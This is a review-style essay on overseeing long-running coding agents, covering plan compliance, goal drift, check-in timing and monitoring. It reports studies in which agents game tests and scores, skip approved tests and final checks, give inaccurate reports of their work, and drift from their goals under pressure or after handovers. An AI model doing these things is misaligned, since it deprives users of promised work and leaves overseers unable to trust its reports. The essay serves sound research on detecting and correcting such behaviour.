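Plan compliance is how closely an agent's actions match the steps and order of the plan it was given. Liu and colleagues measured it in 21,120 trajectories from SWE-agent, a harness for fixing reported bugs in open-source software. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: navigate (find and read the relevant code), reproduce (write a test that triggers the bug), patch (edit the code) and validate (test the fix). The researchers ran SWE-agent with four models and eight versions of the plan, and used a program to label each action with its phase.

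Their score combines three numbers, each between 0 and 1:

- Coverage is the share of the plan's phases that appear at least once in the trajectory.
- Order is the largest number of phases that first appear in the planned sequence, divided by the number of phases in the plan.
- Fidelity is the number of phases in the plan divided by that number plus any extra kinds of work the agent did.

Plan compliance is the cube root of their product:

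compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

In one of the researchers' examples, the agent writes a test to reproduce the bug at step 1, starts reading the code at step 5, patches it at step 8 and validates the patch at step 10. All four phases are present, so coverage is 1. Reproducing, patching and validating come in the right order, but navigation (reading the code) comes too late, so order is 3/4. The agent does nothing outside the plan, so fidelity is 1. The product of the three scores is 0.75, and its cube root is about 0.91.

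The agent failed to fix the bug despite that seemingly high score. In another failed run, the agent read the code, patched it and submitted the patch without writing any tests. It skipped half the plan but still scored about 0.63, with coverage and order both at 0.5.

The score also doesn't reflect what the agent does within each phase. If the analyst's agent completed all four phases in order but removed 11 columns while patching, it would still score a perfect 1. The score measures whether an agent followed the planned method, which is only part of what the analyst wants to know.

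### What happens when the plan changes

The four models departed from the standard plan in different ways. Devstral-small, a specialised coding model, followed the phases in order but added other work, such as running the project's existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug when the task was easy. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but skipped or reordered phases, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely.

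Liu and colleagues then altered the plan. The table compares the results with those under the standard plan.

| Plan given to the agent | What the agents did | Effect on bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None | Kept parts of the usual workflow, though the DeepSeek models often went straight from reading to patching | Fell for all four models, most sharply for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs | Fell for all four |
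| Validation removed | Some agents validated their patches anyway | Fell a lot for GPT-5 mini and only slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | DeepSeek-V3 got caught up in setting up and running tests | Fell slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, more for the DeepSeek models |
| Summary added at the end | Most worked much as before | Little change, except a large fall for DeepSeek-R1 |
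| Patching moved before reproduction | Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | Fell somewhat for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini; no clear change for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | DeepSeek-V3 complied more; the others changed little | Rose for all four |

The researchers conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. A reviewer who deletes a step that looks unnecessary could therefore leave the agent worse off than if it had never planned. However, the effect varied a lot between models. When the plan left out reproduction, DeepSeek-R1 began writing its tool calls in the wrong format on 349 of the 497 main tasks, which caused much of the damage for that model.

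A harness could easily repeat a user-approved plan to the agent with little overhead, or it could intervene only when the agent departs from the plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, which monitors a run for plan violations and steers the agent back. Violations were common in ordinary runs. They also occurred in runs with LivePlan, but none remained in the final trajectories.

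On a harder set of tasks, SWE-bench Pro, compliance was 13% lower on average. Agents often kept reading and patching without reaching validation. This result covers only 31 tasks, which the researchers chose because at least one of the models could solve them with the standard plan. But it is worrying for long runs, where the final checks matter most.

Nobody had approved any of these plans for a particular task. The standard plan was SWE-agent's own, the researchers wrote the variations, and all were generic enough to fit any bug. A plan the analyst approved would name particular tables and columns, which might make it easier to follow but would also give the agent more to get wrong. The models are also older than the ones people now use for long tasks. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the share of reported failures that involved ignoring instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21% between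 January 2025 and June 2026.

### Do agents keep the promises that reviewers add?

After their user study of Waypoint, Felder and colleagues had agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out all 32 accepted plans without human help. They checked whether each of the 51 commitments that reviewers had added to these plans appeared in the code, the tests or the record of the agent's actions. Twenty-two of the commitments corrected what the software should do, 18 asked for tests or other evidence, and 11 concerned how to build the software.

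Agents followed 31 of the 33 commitments in Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 in plans from the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. In six of the seven failures under the ordinary modes, the agent skipped planned tests, final checks or delivery in stages. For example, one developer had the agent copy the original request into the plan so that it could compare the finished work with every requirement. The comparison was the last step of the accepted plan, but the agent never did it.

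In the seventh case, the developer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan called for a shared module. The agent wrote the module but connected it in only one place, and edited the others separately across 34 files. Anyone who checked only that the module existed would have thought the agent had followed the plan.

Waypoint's two failures were a missing screen for restoring deleted items and a list sorted in a way the plan had explicitly ruled out.

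The difference between 31 of 33 and 11 of 18 is large, but it doesn't show that a clearer plan alone makes agents follow it more closely. Waypoint also changes how the agent works after approval by telling it to attach evidence to each check, which should help most with tests and final checks, where the ordinary modes did worst. The two groups also contained different kinds of commitments, and all 51 came from 13 people, so a few bad runs could account for much of the gap.

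An agent can pass a feature's tests without completing the approved plan. In one run under an ordinary plan mode, the agent finished the server side of a feature and stopped without making the web and mobile changes in the plan. Its code also failed type checking, an automatic check that the parts of a program fit together. It still passed every test of the requested feature because those tests covered only the server side.

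Work on standing instructions suggests that agents drop some kinds of commitment more than others. Many projects keep a file of instructions, on matters such as naming and testing, for agents to read at the start of every session. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, checked 2,053 of these instructions against code changes that agents had made in real projects. Agents always followed 54% of the instructions, never followed 37%, and sometimes followed the rest. Average compliance was 64% for instructions about implementation details, 49% for testing and 34% for the development process.

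These files aren't approved plans, and the measurements are rough. About a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant code change, so they could only score 0% or 100%. In a manual check, only 71% of the scripts that measured compliance did so correctly. Still, the low figures for testing and process fit what Felder and colleagues saw, which is that agents seem more likely to build what someone asked for than to check it in the way they asked.

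### When departing from the plan is the right choice

The discussion so far treats every departure from the plan as a failure. That is too strict if Suchman is right that people have to interpret a plan as they act. A good worker who learns that a plan won't work changes it. The analyst's agent did the same when it rewrote the discount lookup. The rewrite wasn't in the plan but saved seven minutes, so an agent that refused to try it would have done worse work even though it followed the plan more closely.

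Liu and colleagues' results give this objection some support. With the standard plan, each model consistently failed to fix between 4 and 16 bugs that it fixed without a plan. In the cases the researchers inspected, the agent followed the plan and wrote a test to reproduce the bug, but the test was wrong, and the agent kept changing its patch to pass it. Without a plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug, though it may have remembered the fix from its training data. The researchers recommend using compliance as a warning signal, not as a target to maximise.

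People also stick to plans for too long. Mittal and colleagues note that aviation researchers call this "plan continuation error". Only 35 of the failures they found on Reddit involved an agent that didn't adapt when circumstances changed, compared with 763 departures from the expected course. These counts suggest that departures bother users far more, but they don't show which problem is more common or more harmful. Users who receive poor work from an outdated plan may blame the plan rather than the agent, and users don't complain about departures that turn out well.

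The comparison with a good worker is imperfect because agents sometimes depart from a plan for reasons other than new facts. When Liu and colleagues put patching before reproduction in the plan, Devstral-small often reproduced the bug first anyway, as it does without a plan. That may be a sensible habit, but it isn't evidence that the agent had learned something about the bug. It also isn't clear that the agents that skipped final checks in Felder and colleagues' study had learned anything that made those checks unnecessary.

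A good worker also tells the person in charge when a change affects what they agreed. Under the renewed approval that Felder and colleagues propose, an agent would likewise report a material departure from the plan and wait for an answer before continuing with it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents, allows for a new authorisation check when a plan changes. It also keeps the record of what the agent did separate from the plan, so that revising the plan can't hide what happened.

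### How a harness could tell which departures are material

A departure is material if it changes something the person relied on when they approved the plan. For the analyst, that includes which figures the report contains, which parts of the system the agent may change, and how the agent will show that the new report is correct.

The harness can detect some of these changes without understanding the work, provided the plan lists its terms in a form that software can read:

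| What the agent does | What the harness can compare | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Tries a different index on the test copy | The table is on the plan's list and the checks are unchanged | Record it and continue |
| Edits the report's schedule | The plan lists the schedule as out of scope | Ask for approval |
| Removes a column from the comparison script | The script differs from the approved version | Ask for approval |
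| Declares the work finished without comparing the reports | The harness has no record of the comparison | Refuse to mark the work complete |
| Finds that finance uses a column the plan assumed nobody needed | The agent's finding contradicts a listed assumption | Ask for approval of a revised plan |
| Loads stored results instead of current sales | The files and checks may all match the plan | Have a model or a person review the change |

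*Implementing the Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes software that does several of these comparisons each time someone saves a version of the code. It checks whether every file belongs to a declared part of the project, whether the code uses only declared dependencies, and whether work marked as done has the required test evidence. A mismatch blocks the change. The checks don't use a language model, so the same code always gets the same result.

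The checks need protection, because an agent whose work fails a test could weaken the test until the work passes. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) recommends that people write or approve the acceptance criteria, that tools turn these into tests, and that any revision be shown line by line against the old version. The analyst would then see that the agent had proposed comparing 29 columns instead of 40, even if it described the change as tidying up the script.

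Clearly stated limits may also prevent some departures from the plan. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) cites a pilot of 76 paired scenarios in which Claude Code, running on the model GLM-4.6, never went beyond the request when the prompt ended by stating what was authorised and what was out of scope. This shows that an agent can respect written limits, but not that it can infer unstated ones.

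The last row of the table is the hardest case, because the agent changes what the report means without breaking any listed term. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can spot changes like this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*. In one experiment, they changed software so that it no longer behaved as documented but still passed its existing tests. Another used real coding sessions, some containing a decision the user later objected to. The models received the evidence in an organised form and had to say whether there was anything the user should know about.

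| Model reviewing the work | Altered software: problems caught | Altered software: false alarms | Real sessions: problems caught | Real sessions: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 86% | 58% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 22% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 76% | 12% | 54% | 16% |

Each figure is based on only 50 examples, and each piece of altered software contained five changes, which made it easier to notice that something was wrong. The real sessions are a better guide. In those, the models either missed many problems or flagged almost everything. If one departure in ten is material, then at GLM-5.3's rates for real sessions, 100 departures would produce about five useful alerts, 14 false alerts and five missed material departures. It would be better to use the simple comparisons wherever possible and the model only for the remaining changes.

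Sun and colleagues also added a review to Codex that compares the agent's work with the original request and plan. In one of their five test cases, the agent was comparing two search methods on 24 problems. A permission error stopped the program from running the problems in parallel, so the agent ran them one after another instead. This seemingly harmless change also altered how the program generated random numbers, so the agent was no longer testing both methods under the same conditions.

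Without the review, the agent mentioned the switch but reported that it had used the same configuration and random seed. With the review, it noticed the difference, restored the original random numbers and ran the experiment again. The new method performed better both times, so the switch didn't change the conclusion, but the user couldn't have known that from the first report. The researchers ran each case only once with the review and once without it.

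When the agent asks the analyst to re-approve a changed plan, the request should show the original term beside the proposed one, with the reason and evidence for the change. For example, if the agent proposes calculating part of the report earlier in the day, the request would show that beside the plan's requirement for current sales data. The analyst can then reject the change, accept a slower report, or ask the sales team whether slightly older figures would do.

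The timing of the request also matters. In Sun and colleagues' design, the agent reviews its own departures from the plan when it is about to end its response. That is soon enough for a short experiment that the agent can rerun. In an eight-hour run, the agent could build hours of work on a departure before reviewing it, so it would be better for the harness to start a review as soon as a tool fails or the agent changes its approach.

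## At what point in a run can goal substitution be caught?

How early a review can catch goal substitution depends on when the agent starts pursuing the wrong goal. The analyst's agent has the wrong goal from the start if it plans to drop columns, but only from hour six if it drifts into reusing yesterday's results. Researchers have mostly studied these two cases separately, and in runs much shorter than eight hours.

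### How long a correction stays useful

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it helps to correct an agent at different points in a run. The researchers used 84 task descriptions that each left out something the agent needed, such as the file format the user wanted. The agent couldn't ask for the missing detail. Instead, it received a message supplying the detail, worded like an afterthought from the user, after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. For comparison, the researchers also ran each task under two other conditions: with the full description from the start, and with the incomplete description and no correction. They tested four models in more than 6,000 runs.

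They argue that a late correction is worth less because the agent has already built on its mistake, and they express this as an upper limit:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is how much the missing information would raise the chance of success if the agent received it at time t, so V(0) is the gain from having it at the start. C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on that information. Suppose having the information at the start would raise the chance of success from 40% to 80%, a gain of 40 percentage points. If three quarters of the agent's actions already depend on a wrong guess, correcting the guess can add at most 10 points. It may add less, because fitting old work to new instructions takes effort and can introduce errors.

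Gulati and colleagues expected C(t) to rise quickly when the goal is missing, since almost everything an agent does depends on what it is trying to produce. They expected a slower rise for a missing input, such as which database table holds the customer records, because fewer steps depend on it and the agent can often find the right table by looking around.

The formula is more useful for intuition than for forecasting, because the researchers didn't measure C(t) and the limit holds only if the agent can't undo its work. An agent that has removed 11 columns from a query can put them back, though it loses the time it spent tuning the shorter query, but it can't take back a report it has already emailed to finance.

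The table gives the results for missing goals and missing inputs on two of the three benchmarks. Each figure is the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Missing information | Known from the start | Supplied at 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
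| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, which tests how well agents use outside tools and services, supplying the goal after 10% of the run was almost as good as supplying it at the start. Supplying it after 30% gave only a quarter of the benefit, and supplying it at 70% or later made no difference.

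The decline for missing inputs was more gradual. Gulati and colleagues conclude that agents can still use them until about halfway through a run. That seems too late for MCP-Atlas, where supplying an input 30% or 50% of the way through raised success by only three points over never supplying it.

On SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, where agents make changes to real software projects, supplying the goal 90% of the way through still raised success from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' summary that any correction after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. Late correction probably helped partly because agents can revise code fairly easily. Some of these runs were also so short that all five corrections arrived at the first action, which would reduce the differences between them.

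Results from the third benchmark, a set of simulated office tasks, are inconclusive. Agents succeeded on only about a fifth of the tasks with missing goals even when they were given the goal at the start, and the timing of the correction made no clear difference.

The steep decline on MCP-Atlas calls for some caution because it comes from 18 combinations of task and model, in runs of 6 to 20 actions. In runs that short, a correction at 10% arrives after the first action or two, which is closer to plan approval than to a check-in. The result is a good reason to settle the goal before work starts, but it doesn't show that the analyst can safely wait 48 minutes, which is 10% of an eight-hour run.

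### Whether the agent asks in time

In another 300 sessions on the office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let the agents ask for what was missing and warned them that the task might lack critical information. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude asked its first at 50%.

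Asking late may not have hurt the agents much in these sessions, because they used the office tasks. On MCP-Atlas, it would have been nearly too late by then to recover from a missing goal. The more important finding is that the agents often never asked, even after a warning.

Newer models did no better on a harder test of the same ability. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 database and software tasks, each with three to five deliberate gaps, such as a missing threshold or two contradictory requirements. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps.

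The four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when given all the information, and 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. On the software tasks, success fell from 67–85% to less than 10%. The researchers chose tasks that agents could rarely pass without resolving every gap in the information, so missing information should reduce success less in ordinary work.

Trinh and colleagues also tested how many gaps an agent can find before it starts. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. The difference is partly by design, because the researchers wanted gaps that appear only during the work. But some gaps would realistically appear only then. For example, nobody could tell from the analyst's request that the discounts table holds both planned and actual discounts.

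How much of this a plan can reveal probably depends on how the agent prepares it. An agent that writes its plan from the request alone is in the same position as the agent that found 11% of the gaps. In plan mode, the agent can usually read the code and the database structure first, so it could find the two kinds of discount and ask about them before the analyst approves the plan. It would still miss a problem that appears only when it runs the new query.

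### Gaming that begins partway through

An agent that understands its goal can still abandon it later. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies when this happens, using 17 models and 38 research tasks, each with a score to reach. When the instructions neither permitted nor forbade gaming the score, agents gamed it in 30.5% of attempts at open-ended research tasks and 2.9% of attempts at tasks that called for a specific piece of code.

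The researchers then searched 57 of these runs for the earliest step where the agent seemed inclined to game the score instead of doing the task. A language model located this step in 51 runs, at a median of 71% of the way through. The step fell in the first third of the run in only one case, in the middle third in 20, and in the final third in 30.

In 27 of the 51 runs, the model linked the start of gaming to something the agent had just observed, such as a weakness in how its work would be scored. In the other 24, it linked the start to the agent's own reasoning. Gaming that starts with a discovery can't appear in a plan the agent wrote before that discovery.

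In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) found a broadly similar pattern using human annotators. They examined 456 runs from three public benchmarks, 314 of which contained gaming. They selected these runs from more than 31,000, and the collection includes some in which someone had set out to elicit gaming, so the share doesn't show how common gaming is. Agents typically did legitimate work before they tried to game the benchmark. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success at 76%.

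The attempt came earlier than the tendency, at 60% compared with 71%, although it is the more definite event and should come later. This suggests that the two sets of runs differ too much for the exact percentages to be reliable. But in both studies, most gaming happened well after anyone would approve a plan. The delay between attempt and success is encouraging, since a review during that time could stop the gaming before it affects the result, though the two medians don't show how long the delay lasts in a typical run.

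### Larger tasks leave more room for gaming

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how much agents game their tests, not when they do it. The researchers had coding agents build 30 programs, ranging from a small tool that reads a data format to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of each feature separately, but the researchers held back a second set that combined the features as a real user would. An agent that built what the specification describes should pass both sets, so the researchers treat the difference between the two pass rates as a measure of gaming.

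Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their scores on visible and hidden tests grew with the size of the program. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), it widened by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. Size is only a rough guide, since it explained about a fifth of the variation.

This definition of gaming is broader than the one Huang and colleagues used. Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked separately but failed together. In the sales report, the totals might be right for each region and for each month, but wrong for one region in one month. An agent that builds such a report may simply have made a mistake. The study is therefore evidence that passing tests means less on larger tasks, and weaker evidence that agents become more inclined to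 cheat on them.

More work didn't reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and in several settings the largest gaps grew as the run continued. In one run, an early version of a program passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software directing the agent later selected a version that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Someone checking in on that run would have seen the visible score rise and probably concluded that it was going well.

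### Goal drift, including drift from another agent

An agent can also move away from its goal gradually, without trying to raise a score. Researchers call this goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put agents in charge of a simulated investment fund and told them either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agents received news articles and emails favouring the other goal, but were never told to switch to it.

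The drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how much less of its budget the agent put into suitable companies under pressure than without it. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for lower emissions. Telling the agent that this was its only goal reduced drift considerably. With the best wording, Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed almost no drift over more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

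In another version, agents had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to the main one. The longer they spent on the temporary goal, the more they drifted afterwards. The analyst's agent could drift in the same way, because it may spend hours trying to make queries faster when speed is only half of what the analyst asked for.

Newer models resist this kind of pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and found almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except the older GPT-4o-mini. The newer models then took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash went on drifting. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it fully. When the earlier agent had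 spent 32 steps on a temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 recovered every time.

Handovers like this can easily happen in long tasks, for example when a person switches to a cheaper model halfway through. If the first agent has already dropped the columns, the second receives a history in which the shorter report looks normal. If the second agent gives more weight to that history than to the request, the analyst's approval of the original plan would offer little protection. Menon and colleagues found that the effect depended heavily on the setting, so it may be weaker in programming than in their investment simulation.

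*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 12 requests in a row. The agents had a standing instruction, and comments in the code contained arguments against it. In the most extreme case, GPT-5 mini obeyed at first but was violating the instruction in every run by the ninth request. The researchers shuffled the requests between runs, so harder requests at the end can't explain the rise in violations. But the comments accumulated during each run, so the rise could be due to the run's length, the repeated pressure, or both.

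The two other models rarely broke the instruction in that experiment. The instruction was also unusual, because it told the agent to skip a security check to save time, while the comments gave reasons to keep the check. Drifting towards security is less worrying than drifting towards an easier target. Still, an agent could find persuasive comments in any codebase. If the code for the sales report contains a note that day-old figures are good enough, the analyst's agent may find it hours after the analyst approved the plan. Saebo and colleagues conclude that organisations can't rely on checking compliance only at the start.

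*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, describes a simulated vending business in which every model had some runs that went badly wrong and rarely recovered. These breakdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's input was, so this simple measure may not predict when an agent will go off course.

### Misreadings before approval, gaming after it

These findings suggest that plan approval can catch a misread goal, because the agent already has the wrong goal when it writes the plan. Plan approval would miss gaming that begins only after approval, as much of it does. None of the studies tested this inference directly, and there are three reasons to doubt or at least qualify it.

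The median run in Huang and colleagues' onset analysis had only eight recorded steps, so 71% of the way through was the sixth step. In an eight-hour run, the same point would come after about five hours and 40 minutes, but nothing suggests that the percentage holds for longer runs. An agent might discover a weakness in its test after 20 minutes or after seven hours. The order of events is more likely to carry over than the percentage, since an agent generally has to work on a task for a while before it learns that the honest approach is failing or that an easier one is available.

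**Onset means the first visible sign.** An agent might decide at hour two that only the timing test matters, yet do nothing unusual until hour six. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measures a similar delay for ordinary mistakes. The researchers had a language model trace 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. In the 88 runs from their main dataset, this error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the error and the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 37 of these runs, the error came before the step human annotators had marked as decisive.

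Most of these errors were bad decisions or invented facts, so they aren't evidence that gaming also starts early. But they do show that the time of the first symptom is a poor guide to the cause. The time when evidence of an error first appears is more useful for deciding when to review a run, and it can come well before the failure. In 72% of the failed runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, and in most of those runs no agent acted on it. A reviewer who read the trajectory could have found the problem sooner than one who waited for the failure.

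**The plan may already contain a measure that the agent can game.** Zheng and colleagues found that the weaknesses agents exploited were typically present in the task before the run began. Their software examined only the task files and, over five attempts, identified between 77% and 100% of the complete routes agents used to exploit these weaknesses, depending on the benchmark. It considered only routes that the files could reveal. Because it is a specialised tool, a person skimming a plan would probably find fewer.

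The analyst won't find anything in the plan about reusing yesterday's results, but will see that the agent is going to measure success with a timing test. The analyst can ask whether a report with old figures would pass that test, and add the test-sale check before the agent discovers that it would.

Better tests don't always solve the problem. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the difference between visible and hidden test results on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On a compiler task it rose by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

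Plan approval comes too early to catch an agent gaming the task, but a person can still use it to find and fix the weakness that would make gaming possible.

### Which checkpoint can see which error

A person can catch an error only if the checkpoint shows it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of agents that act in digital and physical environments, points out that someone approving a high-level plan can't catch a wrong value in a later command. The table applies this to the errors described so far. The entries for ordinary misreadings and gaming draw on the studies above, while the others are more tentative.

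| Error | When there is something to see | Earliest checkpoint that could catch it | What the person needs to see |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the goal | Before work starts | Plan approval | The goal in the agent's own words, and what it will leave out |
| The request has a gap that only the data or code reveals | While the agent explores or works | Plan approval if the agent explores first; otherwise a check-in | The choice the agent has to make, and the options |
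| The agent could pass the test without doing the task | Before work starts | Plan approval | What the test doesn't check |
| The agent begins gaming the test | Often after the midpoint in the runs studied | A check-in after gaming begins | The result of a check that the agent hasn't been working towards |
| The agent drifts gradually | Over many steps | A check-in that covers all the work so far | The original request beside the recent changes |
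| A new agent inherits drift | At the handover | A check-in soon after the handover | The original request beside the new agent's first actions |
| A risky command contains a wrong detail | When the agent requests it | Approval gate | The exact command and its effects |

Gradual drift is hard to see at an approval gate because, as *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes, it emerges from actions that are individually plausible. The paper adds that a check at the end may find the drift only after the agent has spent a lot of effort.

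Wang and colleagues also had their language model judge which safeguards could have addressed each of the 95 failures. Fixing a statement of the task and its limits before work began could have addressed 67% of them, and an independent judge who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have addressed 74%. Human review could have addressed 33%, and the model never rated it the most direct option. These figures are a model's judgments of old transcripts, and nobody reran the tasks with the safeguards in place. They suggest that defining the task and its limits at the start and reading the evidence later are both worthwhile, even for errors that aren't gaming.

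Finding an error also isn't enough to remove it. In 31% of the failed runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem. The agents sometimes retried or changed their plan, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the mistaken assumption behind it. If the analyst notices the missing discount column at hour four and asks only for that column back, the agent may still treat the other ten as unimportant. The correction has to restate the goal of including every column.

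A reviewer has the most to examine once the work is finished, but can still miss what is wrong with it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the results but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although some defects were much harder to find than others. An analyst who opens the finished sales report and sees plausible numbers could easily make the same mistake. Waiting until the end, when gaming could be detected, doesn't help if the reviewer runs only the checks that the agent has already passed.

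### The missing experiment on when people look

All of this evidence concerns when errors begin, when corrections help or what reviewers notice in finished work. No published experiment appears to have varied when human reviewers looked at the same run and measured what they caught.

The closest study is *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026). Three annotators independently reviewed the 56 actions of an agent that struggled for much of a bug-fixing run. At each action, they marked whether the agent should pause, consider alternatives or state what was unclear. This method can show where people would step in, but because all three annotators labelled the whole run, it can't show whether someone who first looks halfway through would notice more than someone who first looks near the end.

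*ReplayRCA* (2026) comes closer to the right design, though its supervisor is a model. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor sees the run so far but doesn't know whether the agent will succeed. It can intervene only once, by replacing the pending action with another. Missing a mistake and disrupting a successful run both count against it, so it can't score well by always intervening at the first opportunity.

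Researchers could adapt this for people by freezing a recorded run at several points and randomly assigning each reviewer to one of them. For the sales report, some reviewers would see only the plan, while others would see the work at hour four, at hour six just after the agent stored its results, or at the end. Some would need to review honest runs so that the researchers could count false alarms. The agent should then continue from each reviewer's correction, because someone who spots the problem at the end may have no time left to fix it.

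## Where should checkpoints go, and how many should there be?

Without an experiment on when people look, a calculation is the best available guide to how often the analyst should check in. Frequent reviews take up the analyst's time, but rare ones let the agent spend longer on a mistake, so the best interval balances the two.

### A formula for the check-in interval

Suppose a review takes c hours, the agent takes a wrong turn r times per hour on average, and a review catches an existing wrong turn with probability p. If the analyst checks in every T hours, reviews take c/T hours for each hour of the run.

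A wrong turn can happen at any point between two reviews, so on average the agent follows it for T/2 hours before the next one. Each review that misses it adds another T hours. It takes 1/p reviews on average to catch the error, so the misses add T(1/p − 1) hours, and the average waste per wrong turn is:

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

Multiplying this by r and adding the cost of the reviews gives the hours lost per hour of the run:

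cost = c/T + rT(1/p − 1/2)

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest when they are equal, which happens at:

T = √(c / (r(1/p − 1/2)))

Suppose a review takes six minutes (c = 0.1) and the agent takes a wrong turn once every 20 hours (r = 0.05). If reviews always catch the wrong turn (p = 1), the best interval is 2 hours. If they catch it half the time (p = 0.5), the best interval is about 1.15 hours. These inputs are illustrative, since the studies described so far don't measure r or p for day-long runs.

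Rough estimates are good enough. With p = 1, reviews and wasted work add up to 48 minutes over an eight-hour run with check-ins every two hours. With check-ins every hour or every four hours, they add up to 60 minutes, only 25% more.

Engineers use almost the same formula to decide how often a computer should save a copy of a program's state, which they also call a checkpoint. In 1974, Young showed in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* that the best interval between saves is roughly √(2 × time to save × average time between failures). This is the formula above with p = 1, because the average time between failures is 1/r. At one IBM installation, saving took 15 seconds and failures came about 14.7 hours apart, so the formula gave an interval of 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), people have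 used Young's formula for fifty years.

Young assumed that a failure shows immediately, as when a program crashes and loses the work since its last save. An agent that takes a wrong turn wastes work until someone catches it. The formula for check-ins includes p because people can miss the wrong turn.

The formula also makes several assumptions that a real run may break:

- Wrong turns are equally likely at any time.
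- All work after a wrong turn is wasted, and the review that catches it leads to a complete correction.
- Every review takes the same time and has the same chance of catching an error.
- An hour of the analyst's time costs as much as an hour of the agent's.
- The run is much longer than the interval.

Some of these are easy to adjust. If the analyst's time is worth four times as much as the agent's, c rises to 0.4 and the interval doubles to four hours.

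### A calculated schedule tested on people

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) tested a more detailed calculation. They first watched eight people supervise agents. When the result was wrong, people usually went back through the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. The researchers' program chooses the pauses that minimise the total expected time, based on how long each of these stages takes and the chance that each step is correct.

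In the main study, 48 people supervised simulated agents that took 8 to 16 steps to fill shopping carts, edit images or play a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the calculated pauses, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the pauses.

Pauses reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and by 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, they increased the time by 4.5%, because a check at the end would have left little to redo.

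These tasks took about four minutes, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so participants had good reason to look for one. The study also compared the calculated pauses only with a single check at the end. In simulations, the calculated schedule was only slightly faster than randomly placed pauses when the number of pauses was about right. When every step is equally likely to fail, the number of reviews seems to matter more than their exact positions.

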